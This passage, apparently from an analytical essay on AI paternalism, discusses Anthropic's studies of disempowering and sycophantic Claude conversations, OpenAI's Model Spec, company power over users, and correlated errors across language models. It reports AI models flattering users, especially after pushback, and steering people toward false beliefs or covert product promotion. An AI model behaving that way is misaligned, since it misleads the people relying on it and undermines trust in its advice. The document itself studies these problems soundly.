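Claude rarely forced its guidance on these people. They asked what to say or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. In its summary of the study, Anthropic attributes the problem to people "voluntarily ceding" their judgment and Claude going along. Writing a break-up message for a woman who asks for one isn't paternalism, but declining so that she has to find her own words might be. In a separate test of model replies, Sharma and colleagues counted refusing, or redirecting users to their own values, as ways to avoid disempowering them. A user who knows exactly what she feels but hates writing could reasonably object to either.

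Sharma and colleagues allow for this. They say deference isn't a problem in itself, and that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. On that view, a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing important. McCord, who worries about judgment fading through disuse, would probably count far more skills as important.

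### How users rated these conversations

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted value judgments that weren't their own or acted against their values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

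The method partly accounts for the apparent finding that people approve of advice when they get it and regret it once they have acted on it. The classifier relies largely on expressions of regret to recognise that someone has acted on advice. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude wrote for them. Eighty are pleased and never mention it again. Of the 20 who regret it, five come back to the conversation and say so. The classifier would find only those five, although most of the 100 were satisfied.

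Users who had adopted a false belief gave a thumbs up more often than average, even when they seemed to have acted on the belief. The method affects this result too, because one sign of an adopted belief was a remark like "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user would make. Still, these cases are a problem for the welfarist's test. If an assistant has convinced a man that his colleagues are spying on him, he may approve of its help for as long as he believes this, so asking him again in six months might not reveal the mistake.

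The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the sharp rise. But users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about obvious mistakes as the models made fewer of them. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which of these factors mattered.

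Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors work there, and its models screened and graded the conversations. The researchers have published their grading instructions, so others can apply the same method to other assistants, but outsiders can't easily recheck the private conversations. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting low rates, but it also reported that users favour potentially harmful conversations, which is not good publicity.

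The severe rates are also less certain than they look. In more than 95 percent of test cases, the classifier came within one level of a human's grade, but that standard counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement. If the classifier graded one in ten moderate belief cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total. It also grades each conversation separately, so its grades can't reflect whether a user later ignored Claude's script, asked her sister instead, or regretted the message a year later.

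### Requests for personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a better idea of how often people want direction. It starts from a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed to about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Just over half of these requests were about health or careers, 12 percent were about relationships, and 11 percent were about personal finance.

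Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. It was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when users objected to what it had said. This sycophancy makes users' approval harder to interpret. Suppose Claude suggests that a man apologise to his brother, but after he objects three times, it agrees that the brother was at fault. If the man then clicks the thumbs up, he is approving of his own opinion rather than Claude's original suggestion.

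Anthropic used the results to train newer models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. It made this change for users' well-being, though users' ratings might not have supported it, because people tend to like flattering replies.

About 22 percent of people who asked for guidance mentioned having sought help elsewhere, and some said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional. The study doesn't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards.

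### What people say they would accept

In surveys, people tend to accept help that leaves the decision with them. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, asked 305 participants about assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. They didn't always see such actions as reducing their autonomy, so some of the resistance must have had another cause. In *From Whether to How Much* (2025), a related study, 272 participants most often chose to delegate part of a task.

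People make a similar distinction when they are the ones interfering. A VoxEU column from the Norwegian School of Economics describes an experiment in which spectators could help someone who had misunderstood the odds of a gamble. More than 85 percent corrected the misunderstanding, but only about a third would remove the risky option.

Some people resist even harmless help. The economist Wendelin Schnedler reports an experiment in which 20 percent of participants rejected help they didn't need and insisted on their own solution, although this cost them something and didn't change the result. They seem to have wanted the solution to be their own work. A welfarist has to take that wish into account, and even an assistant that is always right would frustrate it.

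The most detailed evidence on which decisions people want to keep comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks. The main question asked how much of a task they would hand over to an imagined AI that could handle all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where 32 percent of answers were "none". People were divided on money, with 19 percent wanting AI to do none of the task and 17 percent wanting it to do everything.

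This question is about delegation, which isn't the same as accepting interference. Someone who wants AI to book a whole holiday may still be angry if it refuses to book a risky one. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how they wanted the AI to work. Of the usable answers, 66 percent described help or collaboration, 48 percent described the AI carrying out the task, and some described both. Only 9 percent explicitly mentioned a right to review, approve or override, though the other respondents may have taken that right for granted.

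### Who does the steering, and what they know

Acceptance depends partly on who is steering. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents trusted a human worker more than an AI agent (3.41 against 3.02 out of 5), and trusted a team of both about as much as the human. That comparison doesn't show how an assistant would rank against an employer or a government. UCLA Anderson Review describes experiments by Bang, Shu and Weber that varied who had supposedly designed a nudge, such as smaller plates at a buffet. Acceptance depended partly on what people thought the designer intended. An assistant that earns commission could therefore lose support for a delay that people would welcome from a doctor.

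Government nudges get fairly high approval in such surveys. Sunstein cites strong majorities for nudges towards healthy lifestyles in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia. Sugden suspects that many of these people think nudges are good for others and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. The evidence on this conflicts. In one study both cite, approval was the same whether the question described effects on "people" or on "you", but Sugden cites another with different results.

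Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal* reports that Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues found mixed acceptance of personalization overall, but generally positive views where it serves the individual, as in product recommendations. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 16 percent of the usable answers included a request for the AI to adapt to the person's situation or preferences. Concern about privacy was highest for mental health and personal finance, where an assistant would need some of the most intimate data. But people with more privacy concerns were no less willing to delegate once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors.

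People may also accept data collection while rejecting its use to influence them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 49 percent of respondents wanted AI to be truthful, the most common request. The trait they most often rejected was influencing users' opinions (18 percent). That category includes bias, so some who rejected it may have been thinking more of political slant than of advice about salt.

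### When principles and habits disagree

Surveys mostly capture people's principles, which can differ from the habits that conversation records capture. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) asked people in two waves how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make various decisions, and found less acceptance in the second wave, after chatbots had become popular. But people were delegating more than their survey answers might suggest. Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage, and Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations involved delegating consequential tasks.

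Some of this disagreement may be only apparent. People who use Claude have chosen to, whereas a general survey includes people who avoid AI. Many of the consequential tasks were probably programming, since the sample included Anthropic's coding tool, and letting AI fix a database is no evidence that someone would let it make personal decisions, such as whom to marry. But experience may also change people's views. *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* describes what people say they want, while *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports the opposite preference after real exchanges. In that study, neither kind of advice changed what people did when money was at stake.

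Welfarists can't simply trust users' habits over their survey answers. Their case starts from the claim that people's choices often defeat their own aims, and asking an assistant every evening what to do could be one of those choices. Survey answers aren't necessarily a better guide, since respondents may be imagining an assistant they have never used, and they can claim to be independent without having to act on it.

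Sugden suggests that a better test of whether people want help with self-control is how many use tools that restrict them. He cites a British betting company with 2.7 million online users that let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. Users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. Even if every lock in a year came from a different person, fewer than 6 percent of users would have locked their accounts. Most gamblers may not need the lockout, though, and those who need it most may avoid it. An AI company could run a similar test by offering to hold late-night orders until morning, then counting how many people turned the delay on and how many kept it after a month.

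### What approval can justify

Users' approval when they receive advice can't by itself justify steering them. Thomas would approve of either recommendation, and Claude's users gave higher approval than usual to conversations that might mislead them. A welfarist can learn more from users' disapproval at that moment. If Tom is angry whenever his assistant holds back an order, his anger counts against holding orders back, even if he is grateful a week later.

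Approval in advance is different because it can amount to consent. If Tom switches on the delay knowing how it works, there is no paternalism to justify. But he hasn't consented to the assistant also hiding shops from him, and he has to be able to withdraw his consent to the delay.

The welfarist case for paternalism therefore depends on people like Jonathan, who would refuse the steering and later be glad of it. A company's ratings are a poor guide to how many such people there are, because users who object strongly enough will stop using the assistant, and the ratings will then come from the people who didn't mind.

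## A few companies advising more than a billion people

Anyone who dislikes how an assistant steers them can stop using it and try another. The case for trusting private companies with this kind of influence relies heavily on that freedom. Some of these companies are now very large. ChatGPT alone has more weekly users than any country has people, except India and China.

OpenAI counted 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. ChatGPT reached its first billion users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT's rivals include Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. Many people probably use more than one assistant, so user counts don't translate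 directly into market shares. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company hasn't explained the comparison.

### One decision in a thousand

In Anthropic's sample from spring 2026, people asked what to do in their own lives in about 6 percent of conversations. If the share is the same for ChatGPT, and each user has only one conversation a week, ChatGPT gives personal guidance to 72 million people a week. Suppose an update makes its advice slightly worse, and one in a thousand of these people decides differently as a result. That is 72,000 decisions a week, or about 3.7 million a year. If each one leaves the person $100 worse off, users lose about $370 million a year. An equally small improvement would gain them as much, so scale alone is not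 an argument against steering.

Scale does help the company find out what its steering does. A trial needs about 3.9 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 50.1 percent in the share of people who choose an option. OpenAI could recruit that many from a week's ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice had fewer than a thousandth as many participants. A company can therefore measure an effect on its users that neither they nor independent researchers could detect.

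### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, gives each rule a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI wanted as many rules as possible at the lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

| Level | Who can override the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec | No help with making a bomb |
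| System | Only OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | OpenAI, or the business that builds an app on the model | A diet app's ban on ordering salty food |
| User | Users and developers, if they say so explicitly | Being truthful and objective |
| Guideline | Users and developers, even by implication | Not swearing |

Developers' instructions take priority over users'. If the man who wants ramen is using the diet app, he can't override its ban, and he may not know that the developer has given the model any such instruction.

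Two of the examples in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concern legal choices that a paternalist or a moralist might want to discourage. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first insists on an ethical justification. Most of the harm from such a company would fall on its customers, not on the user, so the example is mainly about lecturing users rather than protecting them.

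The other example, an angry email that the user may regret, is closer to paternalism. It comes from the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model may tell the user that they will probably regret the email and help them reconsider. But OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse", and tells it not to treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

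On the scale of AI paternalism, this rule lets an assistant inform the user and perhaps ask a question before acting, but not act without asking. Tom's assistant could ask whether he really wants to buy a jacket at midnight, but it probably couldn't hold the order until morning unless he had told it to. OpenAI has therefore written down something close to Sunstein's opt-out. Mowshowitz complains, though, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

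Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A model with good character might handle a situation that no rule covers, but a specific rule makes it easier for a user to show that the model broke it and to know what to ask for instead.

### Who writes the rules

OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their apps within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to outside comments, but outsiders have no vote.

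The October 2026 update lets users waive the rule that a model should control and report the side effects of its actions, such as deleting files while tidying a folder. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it made no practical difference. The revision gives users more freedom but somewhat less protection, and a company's staff made that tradeoff for everyone who uses its models.

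OpenAI makes a good argument for keeping written rules as models become more capable, which is that intelligence alone doesn't determine which tradeoffs to make between values. Critics of choice engines say much the same about personal data. The argument also makes it more important who writes the rules, because better models will still need somebody's judgment.

The rules are better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what its models do. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of behaviour that the Spec prohibited. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI still admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The 2025 version also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals, so a cautious answer might serve the company more than the user.

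### Power that a company uses kindly

A government that wants to interfere with people for their own good usually has to pass a law or issue a regulation. Citizens can read it, challenge it in court and vote against the politicians responsible. But an AI provider can change overnight how its model treats every user. It answers to customers, who may not notice the change, and to regulators, who mostly enforce general laws and don't approve each change.

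The contrast is weaker in practice. Few voters choose a party for its policy on portion sizes, and the SEC spent nearly two years on its proposed rule about predictive technology before withdrawing it. OpenAI, by comparison, began rolling back the GPT-4o update within three days. But many people could see what was wrong with that update, while a user who suspected a subtler bias might have to sue to find out whether it existed.

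Some philosophers object to this kind of power even when its holder uses it well. They call being subject to another's unchecked power "domination". Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, give the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody interferes with her, but she still isn't free, because he could have refused. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, they argue that a person is free from domination only if she would be left alone whether the powerful party were friendly or hostile. Great wealth doesn't guarantee this freedom. The Russian oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky could buy almost anything, but he spent nearly a decade in prison after falling out with the government.

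By this standard, OpenAI's rule that its models shouldn't overrule users isn't enough, because OpenAI could rewrite it. Companies' policies on power don't solve this problem either, since they restrict what people may do with the models but don't limit the influence a company gains by advising a billion people. According to *PowerBench* (2026), Anthropic's policy prohibits helping with the illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI's prohibits helping to erode civic participation.

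A welfarist can accept part of the objection as a point about risk. In the savings model, an unbiased AI with an *r* of 0.8 has a loss of 36, compared with 60 for people who choose alone. Suppose a new owner might introduce a bias of 20 points, which would raise the loss to 436. If users have to follow the AI whatever it does, a 6 percent chance of this cancels the expected gain. If they notice the bias at once and go back to choosing for themselves, the AI is still worth using unless the bias is certain.

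The rest of the objection doesn't depend on risk. Pettit's followers would still call the woman unfree if her husband were certain to agree for the rest of her life, while a welfarist would ask how the arrangement made her worse off. Rubel and colleagues hold that a loss of freedom is normally bad but that other values, such as public health, can outweigh it.

### What it costs to leave

Defenders of private provision can reply that an unhappy user can change assistants in minutes, whereas the woman has only one vote. People have to emigrate to escape a government's paternalism. OpenAI relies on a similar argument when it gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who are too restrictive will be "less competitive in an open market". Leaving ChatGPT is also easier in one way than leaving Facebook, because people's friends don't have to move with them.

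But a user who switches assistants may lose the old one's memory of her. Suppose Ann's assistant has a lot of information about her and an *r* of 0.8, which gives a loss of 36 if it is unbiased. A rival she has just started using has an *r* of 0.7 and a loss of 51. The maker of her present assistant could introduce a bias of almost 4 points before the rival's advice became better for her. Even if Ann understood this, she would have no immediate reason to leave over a smaller bias.

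The rival would get to know Ann in time, so she should also consider later years. Suppose her present assistant has a bias of 3 points and therefore a loss of 45 a year. If she switches, she loses 51 in the first year and 36 in each year after that, so she is better off by the end of the second year. Someone with present bias might keep putting off the switch, as people put off saving. The people the welfarist most wants to help may therefore be the least likely to switch, even though the option to switch is supposed to protect them.

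This obstacle is only as large as the benefit of memory. If memory usually matters as little as it did in the month-long UK trial, people can leave without losing much, but an assistant's knowledge of its user also adds little to the case for paternalism. If that knowledge does make the assistant's steering valuable, users lose a lot by leaving unless they can take the memory with them. People may also overestimate what they would lose, and stay because the assistant seems to understand them.

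Leaving a chatbot protects only people who know they have a reason to leave, and most of the readers whose chatbot secretly promoted books didn't notice. It also does little for those who stay, because even if a million people left ChatGPT over a bias, its weekly users would fall by less than 0.1 percent.

### Whether a platform can be a paternalist

Philosophers disagree about whether "paternalism" is the right charge against a company in this position. In *Click‑Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, Donohue (2023) discusses a change Facebook made to its news feed in 2019. The new algorithm demoted posts that linked to sites that got many clicks from Facebook and few from anywhere else, a common pattern for fake news. Rubel and colleagues had called this paternalism because Facebook acted to make users better informed, regardless of their wishes. They thought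 it was justified because everyone affected could reasonably endorse it.

Donohue objects that, on this definition, a company could avoid paternalism by not caring about its users and making the same change purely for profit. That would be absurd advice to give a company. Donohue thinks the definition misses what is wrong with paternalism, which is taking over a decision that belongs to someone else. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but the colour of the coat is normally up to him. Her concern for his welfare doesn't determine which of these decisions is hers to make.

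Donohue argues that control of the news feed belongs partly to Facebook, partly to its users and partly to society. Donohue gives three reasons: Facebook is large enough to shape what a whole society believes, people depend on it for things they can't get elsewhere, and it keeps changing a service that its users helped to build. The reasons about size and about changing the service also apply to ChatGPT. The reason about dependence applies less, because there are several similar assistants, but it would become stronger if memory tied people to one of them.

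This approach usefully separates a company's concern for its users from its control over them. OpenAI may want people to eat less salt and may decide how its model formats a list of dishes, but whether the man eats ramen is his decision. A welfarist will ask why that decision is his. If it is his because people generally do better when they choose their own meals, evidence about welfare could change which decisions belong to users. If it is his whatever the consequences, Donohue's view conflicts with the welfarist's premise. The news feed is an easier case for intervention than the ramen, because fake news harms people other than its reader.

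Donohue also doubts that companies can ever be entitled to act paternalistically, because they aren't their users' caregivers. To a welfarist, being a caregiver matters only as evidence of how someone will behave. It is fairly good evidence, though, since a mother has much less to gain from steering her child badly than a company does from steering its users badly.

### Limiting the providers' control

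Portable memory would be the most direct way to make leaving easier. If Ann could take her history with her, a rival could match her present assistant from the first day, and even a small bias would give her a reason to switch. But the transfer would give a second company her most private conversations, and it might also transfer the bias. An assistant that had nudged Ann towards caution for two years might have recorded that she prefers safe investments, and its successor would treat this as a fact about her.

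The European Union already has some relevant laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Markets Act. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that these laws still need connecting, and that people must be able to contest decisions in practice, which having another product available doesn't ensure. More providers would help Ann only if at least one of them gave her better advice. If rival models had the same bias, switching between them wouldn't help her avoid it.

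Limits that users set for themselves have a different advantage, which is consent. If Tom tells his assistant that it may warn him but must never hide an option or delay an order, he has consented to any warning he gets. But his instruction ranks below the developer's and OpenAI's, so protecting him from them as well would require a contract or a law that stops the company from overriding it. Donohue suggests that Facebook might owe its users a way to opt out of updates to the algorithm. An assistant's users could similarly keep the rules they had signed up for, though that would be harder for OpenAI to offer if the old rules turned out to be unsafe.

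None of these measures would reveal a bias that users can't see, so outsiders would also have to audit what happens to people. A model could follow every rule in the Spec and still leave its users worse off, so checking its compliance isn't enough. Auditors would need access to the company's own randomized tests, since nobody else has enough users to detect a change in one decision in a thousand. They would also need data on outcomes that matter to people, such as debt or health some months later.

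*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that disclosure alone leaves power with the provider, and calls for independent monitoring once a system is in use. It judges public participation by whether the risks people raise lead to the system being redesigned, suspended or shut down. The same test applies to audits. An auditor who found that an update was costing users $370 million a year would have achieved little unless somebody could make the company reverse it.

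## Evidence on uniform advice and shared error

People who take advice from the same AI model, or from similar ones, tend to receive the same mistakes. Because of these correlated errors, advice that is better for each person can be worse for the group. An auditor who checked the advice one user at a time could find that it helped the average user and miss this harm.

### When mistakes don't cancel out

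In the savings model, an unbiased AI with an *r* of 0.8 has an average loss of 36. Suppose *n* people follow its advice. Each person's error has a variance of σ², which is 36 here, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's average error is then

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

| Number of users | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
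| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 18.2 |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 18.0 |

If the errors are independent, one person's excess shares offset another's shortage. With a correlation of 0.5, half the variance comes from an error common to all users, and adding users can't remove it. As the number of users grows, the variance of the average error approaches ρσ², or 18, so the group will typically hold about 4 percentage points too much or too little in shares.

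The correlation doesn't change each user's expected loss, which is 36 either way. If the man who wanted ramen gets a bad soup recommendation, it is no worse for him that a million other people got it too. Shared errors do extra harm when people's choices affect one another, or when people learn from one another's experience.

Suppose 1,000 graduates ask an assistant whether to become teachers or accountants. Half are suited to each career, each field has 500 openings, and the assistant gives 100 graduates the wrong advice. If its errors are independent, about 50 graduates suited to teaching go into accounting and about 50 suited to accounting go into teaching, so nearly everyone finds a job. If the assistant overrates accounting, all 100 errors go the same way, and 600 people compete for 500 accounting jobs. Crowding can also happen in investing, when many assistants tell their users to sell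 the same fund in the same week.

When people get similar advice, they learn less because they have fewer different experiences to compare. Suppose ten people with bad backs each try an exercise routine, and others later copy whichever worked best. The best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical routine if their benefits vary independently, but only about 1.1 standard deviations better if the benefits correlate at 0.5 because an assistant suggested similar routines.

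Crowding can outweigh the gain from better advice. In the savings model, people who choose alone have a loss of 60. If their errors correlate at 0.1, the variance of their average error is about 6. The AI lowers each person's own loss to 36 but raises that variance to 18. If crowding adds twice the square of the average error to everyone's loss, the total loss is 72 with or without the AI. If crowding adds more than that, people are worse off with the AI.

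### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that people can fall into this trap by acting sensibly. They use "monoculture", a term for farming a single crop, to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, and only Maya can do the job. The firms choose in random order. Each firm has its own recruiter, who ranks Maya first half the time and last the other half. Both firms could instead buy an algorithm that ranks her first 70 percent of the time and last otherwise, but it gives both of them the same ranking. A firm's chance of hiring Maya is:

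| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each has a 35 percent chance of hiring Maya, compared with 37.5 percent if both had kept their recruiters. When the algorithm overlooks her, both firms miss her, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed her.

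Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, some algorithm creates this trap. In their model the harm occurs in normal times, whereas the usual worry about monoculture is that an unexpected event will make everyone fail at once. The harm depends on the algorithm being only moderately better than the recruiters. If it ranked Maya first 80 percent of the time, both firms would gain by using it.

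The damage also has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study a more general version with any number of firms and rankings. They prove that the firms' combined result is at least half as good as the best possible one if each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. They find this reassuring, but losing up to half is still a lot, and the guarantee no longer holds if the rankings are biased enough.

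Someone looking for a flat is in a similar position to the firms if every assistant in town ranks the same flat first. The harm falls mostly on other people, so it isn't an internality, and an assistant designed to serve only its own user would ignore it. An assistant could send a few users to their second-best option to preserve variety, but this wouldn't be paternalism, because it wouldn't be for those users' own good. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, reach a similar conclusion about writing. In their model, people may copy an AI's style more than is best for everyone, because they don't count the value that their distinctive style has for others.

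### How often models make the same mistake

People could avoid these problems by using different assistants, if the assistants made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

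| Source of the results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made them.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People taking the same test would also tend to choose those. Errors in the answer key can also make models appear to share mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one question they all chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others 36 of them did, but the paper attributes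 some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

Shared error can also fall when better models give more similar answers. If σ² falls from 36 to 16 while ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, shared error (ρσ²) falls from 18 to 14.4. Individual users also gain a great deal in that case.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and human recruiters would have agreed about them too. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that shared rankings can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

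Asking several models the same question often helps less than expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a user couldn't have told which one.

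By the variance formula, *n* advisers whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, which makes those three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

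Some of that correlation would appear among any forecasters, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters are subject to this too, yet Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between them.

### How alike open-ended answers are

Most personal advice has no agreed correct answer, so researchers have to compare the answers with one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests taken from real use, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. Answers from different models had average similarities in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is identical. Two versions of the model Qwen gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

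Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are less dramatic than they look. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such answers, for instance one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief, typically have a similarity of about 0.7.

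Some of the effect remained. Pairs of answers in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

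The most effective rewordings of the request reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas. These were mostly creative tasks, though, and a lack of variety matters much less in metaphors than in career plans.

### Advice that uses few of the user's facts

Advice can be uniform even when the user supplies plenty of information. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and had them build portfolios from 20 investment products. They then fitted simpler statistical models to find which facts about a client predicted the recommendation. Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, while income had very little. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, meaning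 that a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two.

Suppose two clients both say they are comfortable with risk, but one is saving for retirement in 30 years and the other needs a house deposit in two years. An adviser that mostly ignored the timing would give them portfolios that were too similar, and everyone saving for a deposit would be exposed to the same crash. In the savings model, ignoring relevant facts lowers *r*, and if the AI ignores them for everyone, it can also raise ρ.

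Heuristic collapse was weaker in GPT‑5.4 than in the older GPT‑4o. But GPT‑5.4's portfolios were more alike from client to client, with an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for GPT‑4o. Web search raised GPT‑5.4's overlap by another 0.07, possibly because the searches led it to the same popular products. So using more of a client's facts doesn't guarantee more varied advice.

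These models are partly defensible, because tolerance for risk is a matter of taste and should count heavily. Ross and Lo also generated their clients so that age, income and savings were almost unrelated, whereas a real person's stated tolerance for risk may already reflect all three. Human advisers are not an impressive alternative, since the Canadian ones seem to have made little use of what they knew about their clients.

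The evidence on other kinds of life advice is thinner. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) examined advice about computing careers in ten African countries. Several models gave generic, Western-centred advice even when the request named the country. For example, they oversimplified the language requirements of Moroccan workplaces and overlooked local infrastructure. Meta's Llama did better, mentioning local companies and government schemes. A student in Morocco might therefore get better advice by changing models, though one would not expect this from the results on Colombian law.

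For relationships, *What Did They Mean?* (2026) looked at how three models handled ambiguous social situations, such as a friend who hasn't repaid a loan and may have forgotten it or be avoiding the subject. In 63 of 72 replies, the model recommended an action that made sense only on one interpretation. Gemini did this every time and Claude two thirds of the time. If a model always assumed that the friend had forgotten, everyone whose friend was avoiding the subject would get the same wrong advice. These figures don't show whether models favour one interpretation that consistently.

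### Whether memory restores variety

Personalization seems likely to make advice less uniform across users, since an assistant can use what it remembers about each of them to advise them differently. It can also reduce the variety of suggestions that each user sees.

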